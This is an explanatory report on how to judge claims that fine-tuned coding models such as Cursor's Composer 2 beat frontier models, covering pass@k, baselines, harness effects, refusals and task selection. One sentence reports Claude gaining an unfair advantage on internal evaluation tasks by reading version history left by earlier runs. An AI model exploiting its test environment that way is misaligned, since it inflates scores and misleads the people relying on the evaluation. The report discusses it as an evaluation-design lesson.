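# How to judge claims that a fine-tuned coding model beats a frontier model

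## What the claim says and how a coding score is produced

A coding model is a language model that writes and changes software. A company that sells a coding tool often takes a model trained by another laboratory, trains it further on code, and offers the result in its own product. The launch announcement tends to claim that the new model matches or beats the strongest general models at programming, usually at a lower price. Some of these claims are right, but to judge one, a reader needs to know how a model's work on code is scored as a percentage and how much the word "beats" leaves out.

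A base model is the model that a vendor starts from, and a fine-tuned model is the result of training it further on chosen data or tasks. Researchers also use "base model" for a model that cannot yet follow instructions, but in this report the base may already be a capable assistant. For example, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, a code editor company, names Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, as the base of Cursor's own model.

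The fine-tuned model is compared with a frontier model, one of the strongest general models available at the date of the claim. In late November 2026, these included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Anthropic's Fable 5.2. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ran these models on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields including chip design and law. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering, so a claim to beat the best model means little unless the reader knows what that model is best at.

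### How fine-tuning changes a model

In supervised fine-tuning, the vendor collects pairs, each a request with a correct response. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make responses like the examples more likely. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of only 10 pairs and reports improvements with 50 to 100. People don't have to write the responses. In distillation, a developer records a large model's good answers and trains a smaller model on them. Vendors can also train on plain code without requests. OpenAI's *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (2021) introduced Codex, an early specialist, as a GPT model further trained on public code from GitHub. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of short Python problems, while GPT-3 solved none of them.

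Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For code, that program can run tests. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, this works when experts agree on what a right answer is and a lucky guess doesn't earn the reward. The model must also succeed some of the time already, because a success rate of zero leaves nothing to reinforce. The result therefore depends heavily on the base model, so a reader of a launch announcement should look for the gain over it. That gain is the fine-tuned model's score minus the base model's score in the same setup. If the base model scored 44% and the fine-tuned model scores 48%, the vendor's training added four percentage points.

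### From one task to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading the answers. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set a widely used pattern for coding benchmarks in *SWE-bench*. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue, came with tests, and installed and ran without errors.

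Suppose a company called Alder has fine-tuned a model called Heron and tests it on a task of this type. The repository is a hotel-booking library as it was just before a developer fixed a bug in it. The request is the original complaint that refunds come out a cent short when a stay spans two tax rates.

A model alone only turns text into more text, so the software around it, called the harness, supplies instructions, tools, files and repeated turns. The harness opens a clean copy of the repository in an isolated environment and sends Heron the complaint and a list of tools. Heron replies with a command, perhaps a search for the word "refund", and the harness executes it and returns the output. Heron opens the file that computes refunds, then the one with the tax rates, changes a line that rounds too early, and runs some of the existing tests. This continues for perhaps thirty turns, until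 Heron stops or the harness reaches a limit on time or money. The whole attempt is called a run, and it produces a patch, which is the set of changed lines.

The grader decides whether an answer is correct, and here it is a set of tests. The grading software applies Heron's patch to a fresh copy of the repository and adds the tests that went with the human fix. Some of these tests failed before that fix and passed after it, and they check the refunds. Others passed all along and check that nothing else has broken. Jimenez and colleagues counted a median of 51 tests of this second kind per task. Every test has to pass. Under the SWE-bench rule, as described in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), a partial fix counts the same as no usable patch. If Heron corrects the refunds but breaks the currency conversion, it scores zero for this run.

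Tests are one type of grader. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also describes using models and human reviewers as graders. The guide calls for a clean environment for every run because Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left by earlier runs.

A single run is weak evidence about a task, because the same model can solve it once and fail it the next time. The Codex paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), shows three problems that a version of Codex solved on a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Evaluators therefore often run each task several times and average the results. They usually report pass@1, the share of tasks solved on a single attempt. If a model solves a task in c of n runs, its pass@1 on that task is c/n, and the benchmark score is the mean of these fractions over all tasks.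 The more general pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The paper's estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. With k = 1, this reduces to c/n.

The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose Heron attempts each of four tasks three times. It solves two of them in every run, one in a single run, and one never. Its pass@1 is (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 0)/4, or 58%. Its pass@3 is 75%, because it solved three of the four tasks at least once. A buyer who wants a tool that works every time would look at the share of tasks solved in all three runs, which is 50%. All three figures come from the same twelve runs, so comparing Heron's pass@3 with another model's pass@1 would not show which model is better.

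### The slogan as a sentence with blanks

Alder's announcement reads "Heron beats Summit", Summit being an equally invented frontier model. Written out, any such slogan has this form:

> Model A in setup S scores m points more than model B in setup T, on tasks D, graded by G, over r runs.

The full claim about Heron might be that it scores 2.5 points more than Summit on 120 tasks from the past work of Alder's engineers, with one run per task, graded by the tests those engineers wrote. It would also include that Heron ran in Alder's own editor at its highest reasoning effort (a setting that controls how much a model thinks before and while it acts), while Summit ran in a plain terminal harness at default effort.

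Alder chose every detail in the long version of the claim and could have chosen differently. Nothing in that version is dishonest, and Heron may well be the better model. The baseline Heron has to beat is Summit in setup T, but Alder could have picked a newer rival or a better setup for Summit. The setup alone can change a score substantially. In the original SWE-bench experiments, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the issues when a search program chose which files it saw, and 4.8% of the same issues when the researchers gave it the files that the human fix had changed.

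The tasks in D came from Alder's own work, so Heron may have been trained on them or on similar tasks. The engineers' tests may accept only solutions like those the engineers would have written. The 2.5-point margin on 120 tasks is a difference of three tasks, based on one run of each model.

The margin m can be stated in percentage points or as a relative improvement. A rise from 40% to 44% is a gain of four percentage points and a relative improvement of 10%, and the second figure looks more impressive on a launch page.

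### Three claims under one slogan

"Heron beats Summit" could mean that Heron is better at one narrow job, such as fixing bugs in booking software, or that it is better at coding in general. Launch pages also move from either of these claims to a third, that Heron is about as good and costs less. Each claim needs different evidence, and a vendor can be right about one and wrong about the others.

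For the narrow job, the vendor needs held-out tasks, which are tasks from that job that it did not use in training or in any development decision. The frontier model should also get the help that a sensible user would give it, such as documentation and a few worked examples. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) reports that five examples in the prompt raised GPT-4o's pass@1 from 7.6% to 15.5% on a set of simple problems in Gleam, a young and rare programming language. Some of a specialist's lead over an unaided general model may therefore come from the missing examples. A win on fair terms shows that the specialist is better at that job, but not whether it is better at the vendor's other tasks or at anyone else's.

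A claim that a model is better at coding in general needs much more evidence. The model has to lead across languages and kinds of work, on several benchmarks, preferably ones the vendor did not build. A large benchmark can still lack variety. SWE-bench has more than two thousand tasks, but every one is a change to one of twelve Python projects.

The price claim is now common. For example, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the company's model scores within one point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 64% lower cost. Such a claim needs the score and the cost from the same runs. The cost should be per task, because two models can use very different numbers of tokens (the word fragments that vendors bill for) on the same work. The claim also needs a stated tolerance, such as "at most two points worse", and enough tasks to rule out a bigger loss, because a small test that finds no difference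 does not show that the models are equal.

How much tolerance is reasonable depends on what a failure costs. Say Heron solves 48% of a buyer's tasks at $0.60 per attempt and Summit solves 50% at $2.00. Heron saves $1.40 per attempt but fails two more times in every hundred. If each failure costs the buyer F dollars of an engineer's time, the extra failures cost 0.02F per attempt, and the saving disappears once F reaches $70. Heron is therefore cheaper for quick edits that someone reviews at a glance, while Summit is cheaper when a failed attempt takes up an engineer's afternoon.

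### Why a specialist can win

A claim that a fine-tuned coding model beats a frontier model is plausible. A frontier model has to be good at many things, and there are sound reasons a smaller model with the right training can beat it at one of them.

Rare programming languages are the clearest case. Giagnorio and colleagues tested four general models on the same problems in nine languages, with ten runs per task. The models scored between 59% and 97% on Python and Java, but between 0% and 20% on Gleam and MoonBit, which have very little public code. On the hardest set of problems in those two languages, they scored about 1% at best. Most failures were syntax errors, meaning the models could not write valid code in the language, whether or not they understood the problem. Further training on the small amount of available code raised scores on the hardest problems to around 15%, and a refinement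 that restored the model's ability to follow instructions raised them above 25%. The general models tested, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, are old, and newer ones have probably learned more Gleam since, but the mechanism still holds for any language that is scarce in the training data.

Small models can also outperform much stronger ones this way. In *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026), training on code in Pharo, another rare language, raised a 3-billion-parameter model from 71.5% to 83.7% pass@1 on one set of completion problems. The paper's best small models completed code about as accurately as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and a 480-billion-parameter open model, or more accurately. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the same explanation for why an 8-billion-parameter model beat a 756-billion-parameter one in FORM, a language for algebra in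 physics.

Private conventions work in a similar way. A company's internal libraries, naming rules and billing logic are absent from public code, so a general model has to learn them again in each run. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on ten tasks from private company codebases. The best, Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, resolved 38.8%. That leaves room for a specialized model to do better, but it does not show that fine-tuning would produce one. *Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation* (Freire, 2026) provides somewhat closer evidence. Freire adapted small models to particular Python libraries, and fine-tuning gave higher accuracy on most tasks than putting examples or retrieved documents in the prompt. However, those libraries were public, and the study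 compared ways of adapting small models without testing a frontier model.

A task that stays the same for months also favours specialists, because the vendor can collect thousands of examples of the exact task. *SLM Finetuning for Natural Language to Domain Specific Code Generation in Production* (2026) describes small models trained on 68,000 plain-language requests, each paired with the matching program in a company's own workflow language. No prompt could hold that many examples, though they go out of date if the workflow language changes. According to OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a fine-tuned model can also work from shorter prompts, and a smaller, cheaper model can excel at a job for which a large one costs too much.

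Finally, a vendor that owns the harness can train its model there, with the same tools and instructions that customers will use. A general model hasn't had that training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives scores from an independent coding index for Composer 2.5, which Cursor trained in a simulated version of its own harness. In Cursor's harness, Composer 2.5 scored 63 and beat both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In their makers' harnesses, at high effort settings, those two models scored 67 and 65.

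As far as anyone has measured, no harness is better than the others overall. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested three harnesses with seven models on one set of hard tasks. Each harness came first with some model, but no two harnesses differed when results were averaged over the models. The effect of a harness depended on which model it was paired with. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) changed only how a harness shortened old tool output and responded to stalled work, and the same model then solved more tasks when its context was limited. Lewis concludes that evaluators should treat the model and harness together as the thing being tested. For Heron, this means that a win inside Alder's editor holds for people who use that editor, but anyone who plans to run the model elsewhere can only guess whether it would win there too.

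## Choosing the models to compare against

A launch announcement usually compares the new model with one other, the strongest model the vendor can claim to have beaten. That comparison helps a customer who is thinking of switching, but it doesn't show whether the result came from the vendor's training, the base model, the instructions in the harness or a weak comparison model. To tell these apart, a vendor needs four baselines: the current frontier model, the unmodified base model, the base model with good instructions and documentation, and its own previous version.

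### What each baseline isolates

Alder, the invented company, announced that Heron beat Summit by 2.5 points on 120 of Alder's own tasks. Suppose that Alder now runs everything in one harness, adds the missing baselines, and gets these results:

| Model | Tasks solved, of 120 | Score | Heron's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 60 | 50.0% | |
| Summit, the frontier model | 57 | 47.5% | 2.5 points |
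| Base model, untouched | 51 | 42.5% | 7.5 points |
| Base model with Alder's documentation in the prompt | 58 | 48.3% | 1.7 points |
| Heron's previous version | 54 | 45.0% | 5.0 points |

A customer who now pays for Summit cares most about Heron's 2.5-point lead over it. That lead is little evidence of what Alder's training achieved, because the base model might have been almost as good before fine-tuning. In this case, fine-tuning raised the score by 7.5 points, with Heron solving nine more tasks than its base model.

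But most of that gain was available without any training. With Alder's documentation and a few worked examples in its prompt, the base model solves seven more tasks than before, only two fewer than the fine-tuned model. It also beats Summit by one task, so Alder should give Summit the same documentation before crediting fine-tuning with the win. Prompts can matter this much in practice, as in the experiments on the rare language Gleam, where five examples roughly doubled GPT-4o's score.

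Comparing a model with its previous version mainly helps existing customers decide whether to upgrade. It is a poor measure of the fine-tuning, because a vendor can change the base model between versions and the improvement may come from that change.

A comparison that leaves out the frontier model can still show that the vendor's training helped, but not how the result compares with rivals. If it leaves out the untouched base model, Heron may still be the better product, but nobody outside Alder can tell how much of its performance is due to Alder's work, and a company able to run the base model itself doesn't know what it would be paying extra for. If it leaves out the base model given documentation, a few pages of text might have supplied everything the training taught Heron. Leaving out the previous version matters least, and a new customer can usually do without it.

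A test can reasonably omit some of these models. Someone choosing between two finished products may not care where their quality comes from, and comparing only Heron and Summit is good enough for that person. The base model matters when the vendor claims that its training improved the model, or when the buyer could use the base model directly.

### Composer 2 against its rivals and its base

Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 and described it as frontier-level at coding. The technical report that followed has most of the baselines a reader would want. Cursor tested the models on three benchmarks: CursorBench, which it built from its own engineers' work; SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists of repository issues in several programming languages; and Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out on a command line. These are the main rows, in percent:

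| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual | CursorBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.7 | 73.7 | 61.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 (base model) | 47.3 / 50.8 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 36.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 47.9 | 65.9 | 44.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | 58.0 / 65.4 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.5 / 75.1 | 76.8 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 64.8 / 77.3 | 74.8 | 59.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.5 / 62.2 | 68.3 | 56.5 |
| GLM-5 | 59.6 / 56.2 | 66.9 / 73.3 | 42.7 |

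If a cell has two figures, Cursor measured the first in its own harness and the model's developer published the second. For Anthropic's models on Terminal-Bench, however, Cursor took the first figure from the benchmark's public leaderboard, where the models ran in Claude Code.

Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, 3.7 points above the leaderboard's 58.0 for Opus 4.6 and 3.7 points below the 65.4 that Anthropic published for the same model. Both Opus 4.6 scores are genuine, and The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) describes the higher one as an additional, optimized value. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* notes that evaluators report scores on the benchmark for pairs of model and agent software. TechInformed found a third score for Opus 4.6 on the public leaderboard, 62.9 give or take 2.7, in the Terminus 2 harness. Composer 2's score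 is inside that range, so the fairest conclusion is that the two models were about level on this benchmark.

Most readers saw Composer 2 reported as beating Opus 4.6. VentureBeat's launch coverage put Composer 2 ahead of Opus 4.6, which it listed at 58.0, as Cursor's chart did. Cursor's rule for the chart was reasonable. According to a footnote in its *Introducing Composer 2*, it gave each rival the higher of the official leaderboard's score and Cursor's own measurement. This rule excluded Anthropic's own figure of 65.4 for Opus 4.6. However, the chart listed GPT-5.4 at 75.1, which the technical report lists as OpenAI's own figure. The chart therefore used the developer's figure for GPT-5.4 but a leaderboard figure for Opus 4.6 that was lower than Anthropic's. It also showed GPT-5.4 well ahead of Composer 2, and Cursor never claimed to lead everywhere.

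The 58.0 later turned out to be a weak baseline for another reason. In May, Terminal-Bench (2026) released a revision that repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 improved by 12.1%, the most of any model and agent pair the maintainers compared, so the faulty tasks had lowered its score more than the others'. Composer 2 might have improved on the repaired tasks too.

The comparison with the base model depends even more on which score is used. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Its base model, Kimi K2.5, scored 65.1 in Cursor's harness and 73.0 according to Moonshot, so the gain is either 8.6 points or 0.7.

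The 8.6-point difference is the better measure of the gain, since both models ran in Cursor's harness. But Cursor trained Composer 2 in that harness, while Moonshot did not train Kimi K2.5 there. Cursor's prompt was also just one sentence asking the model to solve the issue, with no instructions about writing or running tests. Every model with both a Cursor score and a developer-reported score on this benchmark did worse in Cursor's harness. Anthropic's two Opus models scored about two points lower each, GLM-5 scored 6.4 lower and Kimi K2.5 scored 7.9 lower. Some of the 8.6 points therefore probably reflect skill at working inside Cursor. That skill is useful to Cursor subscribers, so 8.6 is the relevant number for them.

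The 0.7-point difference may better show whether Cursor's training made the model better at fixing bugs in general, although it compares two models in two different setups. The table has no score for Composer 2 in the setup that Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which would allow a direct comparison. Outsiders could not easily measure it, because at launch VentureBeat found no sign that Composer 2 was available outside Cursor. The table also has no score for Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness with a carefully written prompt, which might have recovered some of the lost 7.9 points.

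The gain over the base model is clearer on the other two benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, it is 14.4 points using Cursor's figure for Kimi K2.5 and 10.9 using Moonshot's. On CursorBench, which is made of Cursor's own work, the score rises from 36.0 to 61.3. This gain of 25.3 points is the largest of the three, which could be because the training suited the customers' tasks or because the benchmark suited the training. Even so, it would be wrong to conclude from the 0.7 alone that Composer 2 was just Kimi K2.5 renamed.

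GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, makes a useful fifth baseline. Cursor had considered it as a base, and it scored higher than Kimi K2.5 on all three benchmarks in Cursor's harness. On Terminal-Bench it came within 2.1 points of Composer 2 without any training by Cursor. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after looking at coding knowledge, how well a model kept track of edits to a file, and how well it predicted Cursor's private code. It deliberately ignored agent benchmarks because reinforcement learning changes those scores so much. The choice may well have been right, but the size of a gain depends partly on how low the base model starts. A buyer able to run open models should therefore ask for the best of them as a baseline, whichever one the vendor built on.

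### How the base model came out

Cursor didn't name a base model in the launch post, and the post's score table listed only Composer 2, Composer 1.5 and Composer 1. Cursor attributed the improvement to its "first continued pretraining run", which it said provided "a far stronger base" for reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on large amounts of plain text or code. A reader who didn't know that could easily have thought that Cursor had trained the model from scratch.

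A developer found out otherwise within hours. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that an X user called Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a local proxy server and read the model's identifier, which included the string "kimi-k2p5-rl". The Decoder instead credits Moonshot employees with the discovery. Lee Robinson of Cursor soon confirmed the finding. In a post that Dataconomy reproduces, Robinson said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing and that this was why the benchmark results were "very different". Moonshot's statement, which Willison (2026) quotes, congratulated Cursor and confirmed that Cursor was using the model under an authorized commercial partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger conceded that it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to do better with the next model.

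Readers need the scores as well as Robinson's argument from computing power, because Cursor could do three quarters of the computing without producing a model that performs differently from the base model. On two benchmarks, the results were very different. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's technical report describes Composer 2's performance as similar to the base model's, though the 8.6-point difference it reports would have allowed a stronger claim.

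The omission also made Cursor's training look less effective than it was. Readers of the launch post could compare Composer 2 only with Composer 1.5, which it beat by 17.1 points on CursorBench. It beat its base model, Kimi K2.5, by 25.3 points. The choice of baseline made little difference on the two public benchmarks, because Kimi K2.5 scored within a point of Composer 1.5 in Cursor's harness. But without the base model's scores, readers couldn't rule out that the improvement over Composer 1.5 came entirely from a better base model.

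To its credit, Cursor then named Kimi K2.5 in the technical report, included it in the score table, and printed Moonshot's higher figures beside its own. Readers need the 73.0 to work out from the table that the gain might be as small as 0.7. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, the blog post that introduces the document, names the base model but still gives only the improvement over the previous version, Composer 1.5. Rush puts it at 37%, while the printed scores work out to 39%.

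### Old scores for a rival that has moved on

Even the right baseline model can be out of date. In the best-known case, in August 2023, two groups announced within days of each other that their fine-tuned versions of Code Llama, Meta's open model, had beaten GPT-4. Both used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems on which OpenAI had tested Codex.

Phind, a start-up, trained two 34-billion-parameter versions of Code Llama on about 80,000 programming problems with solutions. Training took three hours on 32 graphics processors. The models scored 67.6% and 69.5%, which Phind compared with 67% for GPT-4. A group called WizardLM then released WizardCoder-Python-34B, which scored 73.2%. The group wrote in its model card, *WizardCoder*, that the model surpassed GPT-4's 67.0%.

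The 67% score for GPT-4 came from OpenAI's March 2023 report on the model. By late August, it no longer reflected what GPT-4 users would get. WizardLM tested the current version through OpenAI's programming interface on 26 August and measured 82.0%. *WizardCoder Python 7B V1.0*, a copy of the original model card, preserves the note in which WizardLM published both scores. The fine-tuned model beat the March score by 6.2 points but fell short of the August score by 8.8. For a developer choosing a tool that week, the August score was the relevant comparison, whether GPT-4 had improved or the later test simply suited it better.

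Later measurements showed a wider gap. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), which introduced a widely used stricter version of HumanEval, tested all these models in one setup. On the original tests, GPT-4 scored 88.4%, WizardCoder 73.2% and a Phind model 71.3%. The old number still appeared in other people's tables. One ranking in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists GPT-4 twice, once above WizardCoder with a score of 82 and once below Phind's model with a score of 67.

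WizardLM did label its baseline with a date, and its academic paper was more careful than its announcement. *WizardCoder* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) claimed only that the 34-billion-parameter model was comparable to GPT-3.5 on HumanEval and better on the stricter version. The independent study found the same. Both models scored 73.2% on the original tests, and with the extra tests WizardCoder scored 64.6% and GPT-3.5 scored 63.4%. The paper's main table still used OpenAI's figure of 67.0 for GPT-4, but a separate chart used newer results.

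The gain over the base model also held up. Code Llama's Python version scored 53.7% before the extra training and 71.5% afterwards in the paper's own averaged test. The Decoder's *Fine-tuned Meta Code Llama outperforms GPT-4 in key benchmark* printed the base models' scores next to Phind's, showing gains of 16 to 19 points. Fine-tuning had raised a model from well below GPT-3.5 to about its level, and only the comparison with GPT-4 was wrong.

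An old score isn't a good enough comparison when the current model scores fifteen points higher and costs a few cents per request. There are legitimate reasons to use an old score, since it is free, anyone can look it up, and the developer has vouched for it. A company may also withdraw a model before others can test it again.

Baselines now go out of date faster. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 early in 2026, it claimed the highest score on Terminal-Bench (*Claude Opus 4.6*). By the time Composer 2 launched in March, GPT-5.4 was almost ten points ahead of Opus 4.6 on the developers' own figures. On the repaired benchmark, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists GPT-5.5 at 83.2%, in an entry dated five weeks after Composer 2's launch. By 1 October, the leaders in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) were Opus 5.5 at 87.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 87.3%. These scores aren't directly comparable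 with Composer 2's 61.7, because the repairs changed the tasks. But the frontier had moved past both Composer 2 and Opus 4.6 by October, so a buyer who read then that the two were rivals needed a newer comparison, though the original may have been fair in March.

### Refusals counted as failures

A frontier model sometimes scores zero on a task because a safety filter blocked the request. In Cursor's Terminal-Bench tests, OpenAI's filters blocked five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex. Cursor scored each as zero and said so in a footnote to the table.

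Counting a rival model's refusals as failures is defensible. A developer whose request is refused gets no working code, and the filter is part of the service the developer pays for. A vendor that dropped refused tasks from the rival's total would be testing a product that customers cannot buy.

The objection to scoring refusals as zero is that a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the work. A filter may block a few unusual benchmark tasks but nothing in a company's billing software. In that case, the benchmark score understates how well the frontier model would work for that company.

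If the filters refused the same tasks in every run, we can calculate the most that the zeros could have lowered each score. GPT-5.4 scored 66.5 with its five refusals counted as failures. Those five of the 89 tasks are worth 5.6 percentage points, so it would have scored 72.1 if it had solved them all. On the 84 tasks it attempted, it scored 70.5. GPT-5.3 Codex's three refusals are worth at most 3.4 points, which would raise its score from 64.8 to 68.2.

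The five tasks have to be removed from Composer 2's total as well as GPT-5.4's, or the comparison would be unfair in the other direction. Nobody outside Cursor knows how Composer 2 did on them. If it solved all five, its score on the remaining 84 is 59.4, and if it solved none, 65.4. GPT-5.4's lead is then between 5 and 11 points, compared with 4.8 in the published table. The refusals therefore made its published lead smaller but didn't change which model scored higher.

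With a smaller margin, refusals could have decided the result. A two-point lead on a benchmark of this size amounts to fewer than two tasks, so three refusals are enough to create it. Vendors should publish the score with refusals counted as failures, the number of refusals, and both models' scores on the tasks that neither refused. Cursor published the first two. Buyers should then check whether the refused tasks resemble their own work.

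### Measuring rivals or quoting their developers

Refusals also explain only part of the gap between Cursor's scores and OpenAI's. OpenAI reported 75.1 for GPT-5.4, 8.6 points above Cursor's measurement, and refusals account for at most 5.6 of those points. For GPT-5.3 Codex, they account for at most 3.4 of the 12.5-point gap. The rest must come from something else, such as the harness, the settings or chance.

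Vendors who quote a rival's self-reported score can argue that the rival knows how to get the best from its own model, and they avoid suspicion of having handicapped it. But the rival chose the harness and settings, and has its own reasons to publish a flattering number. Independent testers don't always get the same result. Cursor's later page for Composer 2.5 quotes OpenAI's score of 82.7 for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench, while Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports 73.2 in a different harness.

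Scores that developers report for their own fine-tuned models can also differ from independent measurements. Luo and colleagues reported 71.5% for WizardCoder on HumanEval, averaged over 200 attempts per problem. The independent study measured 61.6% with the same number of attempts and the same randomness setting. If a vendor compares its own 71.5% with a score that somebody else measured for a rival, about ten points of the difference may not reflect any difference between the models.

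A vendor that runs every model itself avoids that mismatch but may put its rivals at a disadvantage. It knows its own model better than theirs, and its harness may suit only the model it trained there. A rival's lower score in the vendor's tests doesn't prove bad faith, and the vendor's setup can also raise a rival's score. On Terminal-Bench, GLM-5 scored 59.6 in Cursor's harness and 56.2 in its developer's report.

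A third practice is to use the highest available score for each rival, as Cursor did for its launch chart. This makes a win more convincing. It works less well for measuring differences between models, because each rival may have run in a different harness. The result also depends on which scores count as available. For example, counting Anthropic's score of 65.4 would have reversed Cursor's result against Opus 4.6.

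Mixed columns are hard to read even when the vendor labels everything. In the full Terminal-Bench column of Cursor's technical report, Composer 2 ranks third by the first figure listed for each model, but fifth by the developers' own figures for its rivals. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both move from just behind it to just ahead.

The best rule is for the vendor to run every model itself, print the developer's score beside its own, and explain the gap. Cursor did the first two for most of its table. Explaining the gap takes more work. The vendor can start by trying to reproduce the developer's score in the developer's own harness. If that fails, it checks the model version, the settings, and any refusals or crashes, since one of these may be lowering the score in every harness. If it succeeds, the vendor moves the model into its own harness and changes nothing else, so any drop in the score is due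 to the change of harness.

Moonshot reports a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, while Cursor reports 65.1, and the 7.9-point gap is unexplained. If Cursor had reproduced the 73.0 and then seen the score fall to 65.1 in its own harness, customers would know that most of Composer 2's 8.6-point gain over Kimi K2.5 was adaptation to Cursor. If Cursor had been unable to get above 65.1 in any harness, the gain would look much more like an improvement in the model itself.

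## Which tasks were used, and whether the model had seen them

Even against the right baselines, a fine-tuned model can win because the vendor's tasks happen to suit it or because those tasks were in its training data. A benchmark score estimates how a model would do on a larger body of work, and the estimate is good only if the tasks resemble that work and are new to the model.

### Judging a sample of tasks

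A reader needs to know who chose the tasks, what larger set they came from, how old they are, and whether the vendor looked at the scores while still training the model.

Heron beat Summit on a set of 120 tasks that Alder's engineers chose from their own past work on booking software. Another travel company could take the result fairly seriously, but a bank could not, because nobody has tested Heron on anything like a bank's code. The engineers may also have favoured tasks with clear descriptions and good tests, which are easier to grade, and passed over the messy jobs that take up much of a working week.

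Public benchmarks can be just as narrow. SWE-bench is built from formal GitHub issues, which are written differently from the requests developers make to a coding assistant in their editor. *Saving SWE-Bench* rewrites such issues as editor requests and argues that the formal versions overestimate what agents can do, especially at fixing bugs.

The age of the work matters because a model may have trained on anything that was public at the time.

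Using test scores to guide development can inflate a model's reported score, even if the vendor never trains on the test tasks. Suppose Alder saves ten versions of Heron during training and tests each on the same 120 tasks. All ten are equally good, but their scores range from 44% to 50% by chance. Alder ships the version that scored 50% and reports that figure, which is too high because Alder picked the luckiest version. The same thing happens more slowly when a vendor adjusts its training data after each disappointing result. Held-out tasks therefore have to stay out of development decisions as well as training.

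### Benchmarks that vendors build themselves

Cursor built CursorBench from the coding sessions of its own engineers. According to Cursor, the median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two public SWE-bench sets. The median request is 390 characters long, compared with medians of 1,185 to 3,055 for the public benchmarks. In one example, which many professional programmers would find familiar, an engineer says a job is marked as failed even though its second and third attempts succeeded, points to a file and some server logs, and asks for a fix. The logs contain unrelated warnings, and the cause is a fault in a tool that translates the code into an older form of the language.

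Outsiders can't inspect most of CursorBench. Cursor also replaces the tasks as its engineers' work changes, and the median task in the third version is more than twice as large as in the first, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. Epoch AI takes the CursorBench results it lists from Cursor's leaderboard, so they don't independently confirm Cursor's numbers.

CursorBench is also tied to Composer 2's training. Cursor tried to make training resemble real use of its product as closely as possible, and its report lists benchmarking with CursorBench as one of the methods it used to that end. It also tracked scores on CursorBench tasks during reinforcement learning. This would favour Composer 2 even if none of the tasks were in the training data, and it probably accounts for some of the model's 25.3-point gain over its base model on CursorBench.

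Even so, CursorBench is useful evidence. It placed GPT-5.4 above Composer 2, so it doesn't always rank Cursor's own model first. For a company whose engineers work much as Cursor's do, a fresh and realistic test may predict a model's performance better than a public benchmark would. It becomes less predictive as the company's work differs more from Cursor's.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks based on their own repositories, spending more than 40 hours on each, and set the conditions a change would have to meet before they would accept it. A solution that fails an essential condition scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted score. The original set has 150 tasks, and Cognition takes its headline scores from the hardest 100.

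FrontierCode reflects its owner's habits less than CursorBench does because the repositories' maintainers wrote the tasks, although a Cognition researcher reviewed each one. Cognition keeps the tasks private and offers to test other developers' models on them. The repositories are public, so a model may have seen the code in training, and perhaps also the change that the project eventually adopted. Having seen that change would help less than one might expect, because it often differs from the reference solution. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the two differ in 60% of the original tasks and 80% of the newer ones, partly because reviewers found mistakes in the projects' changes.

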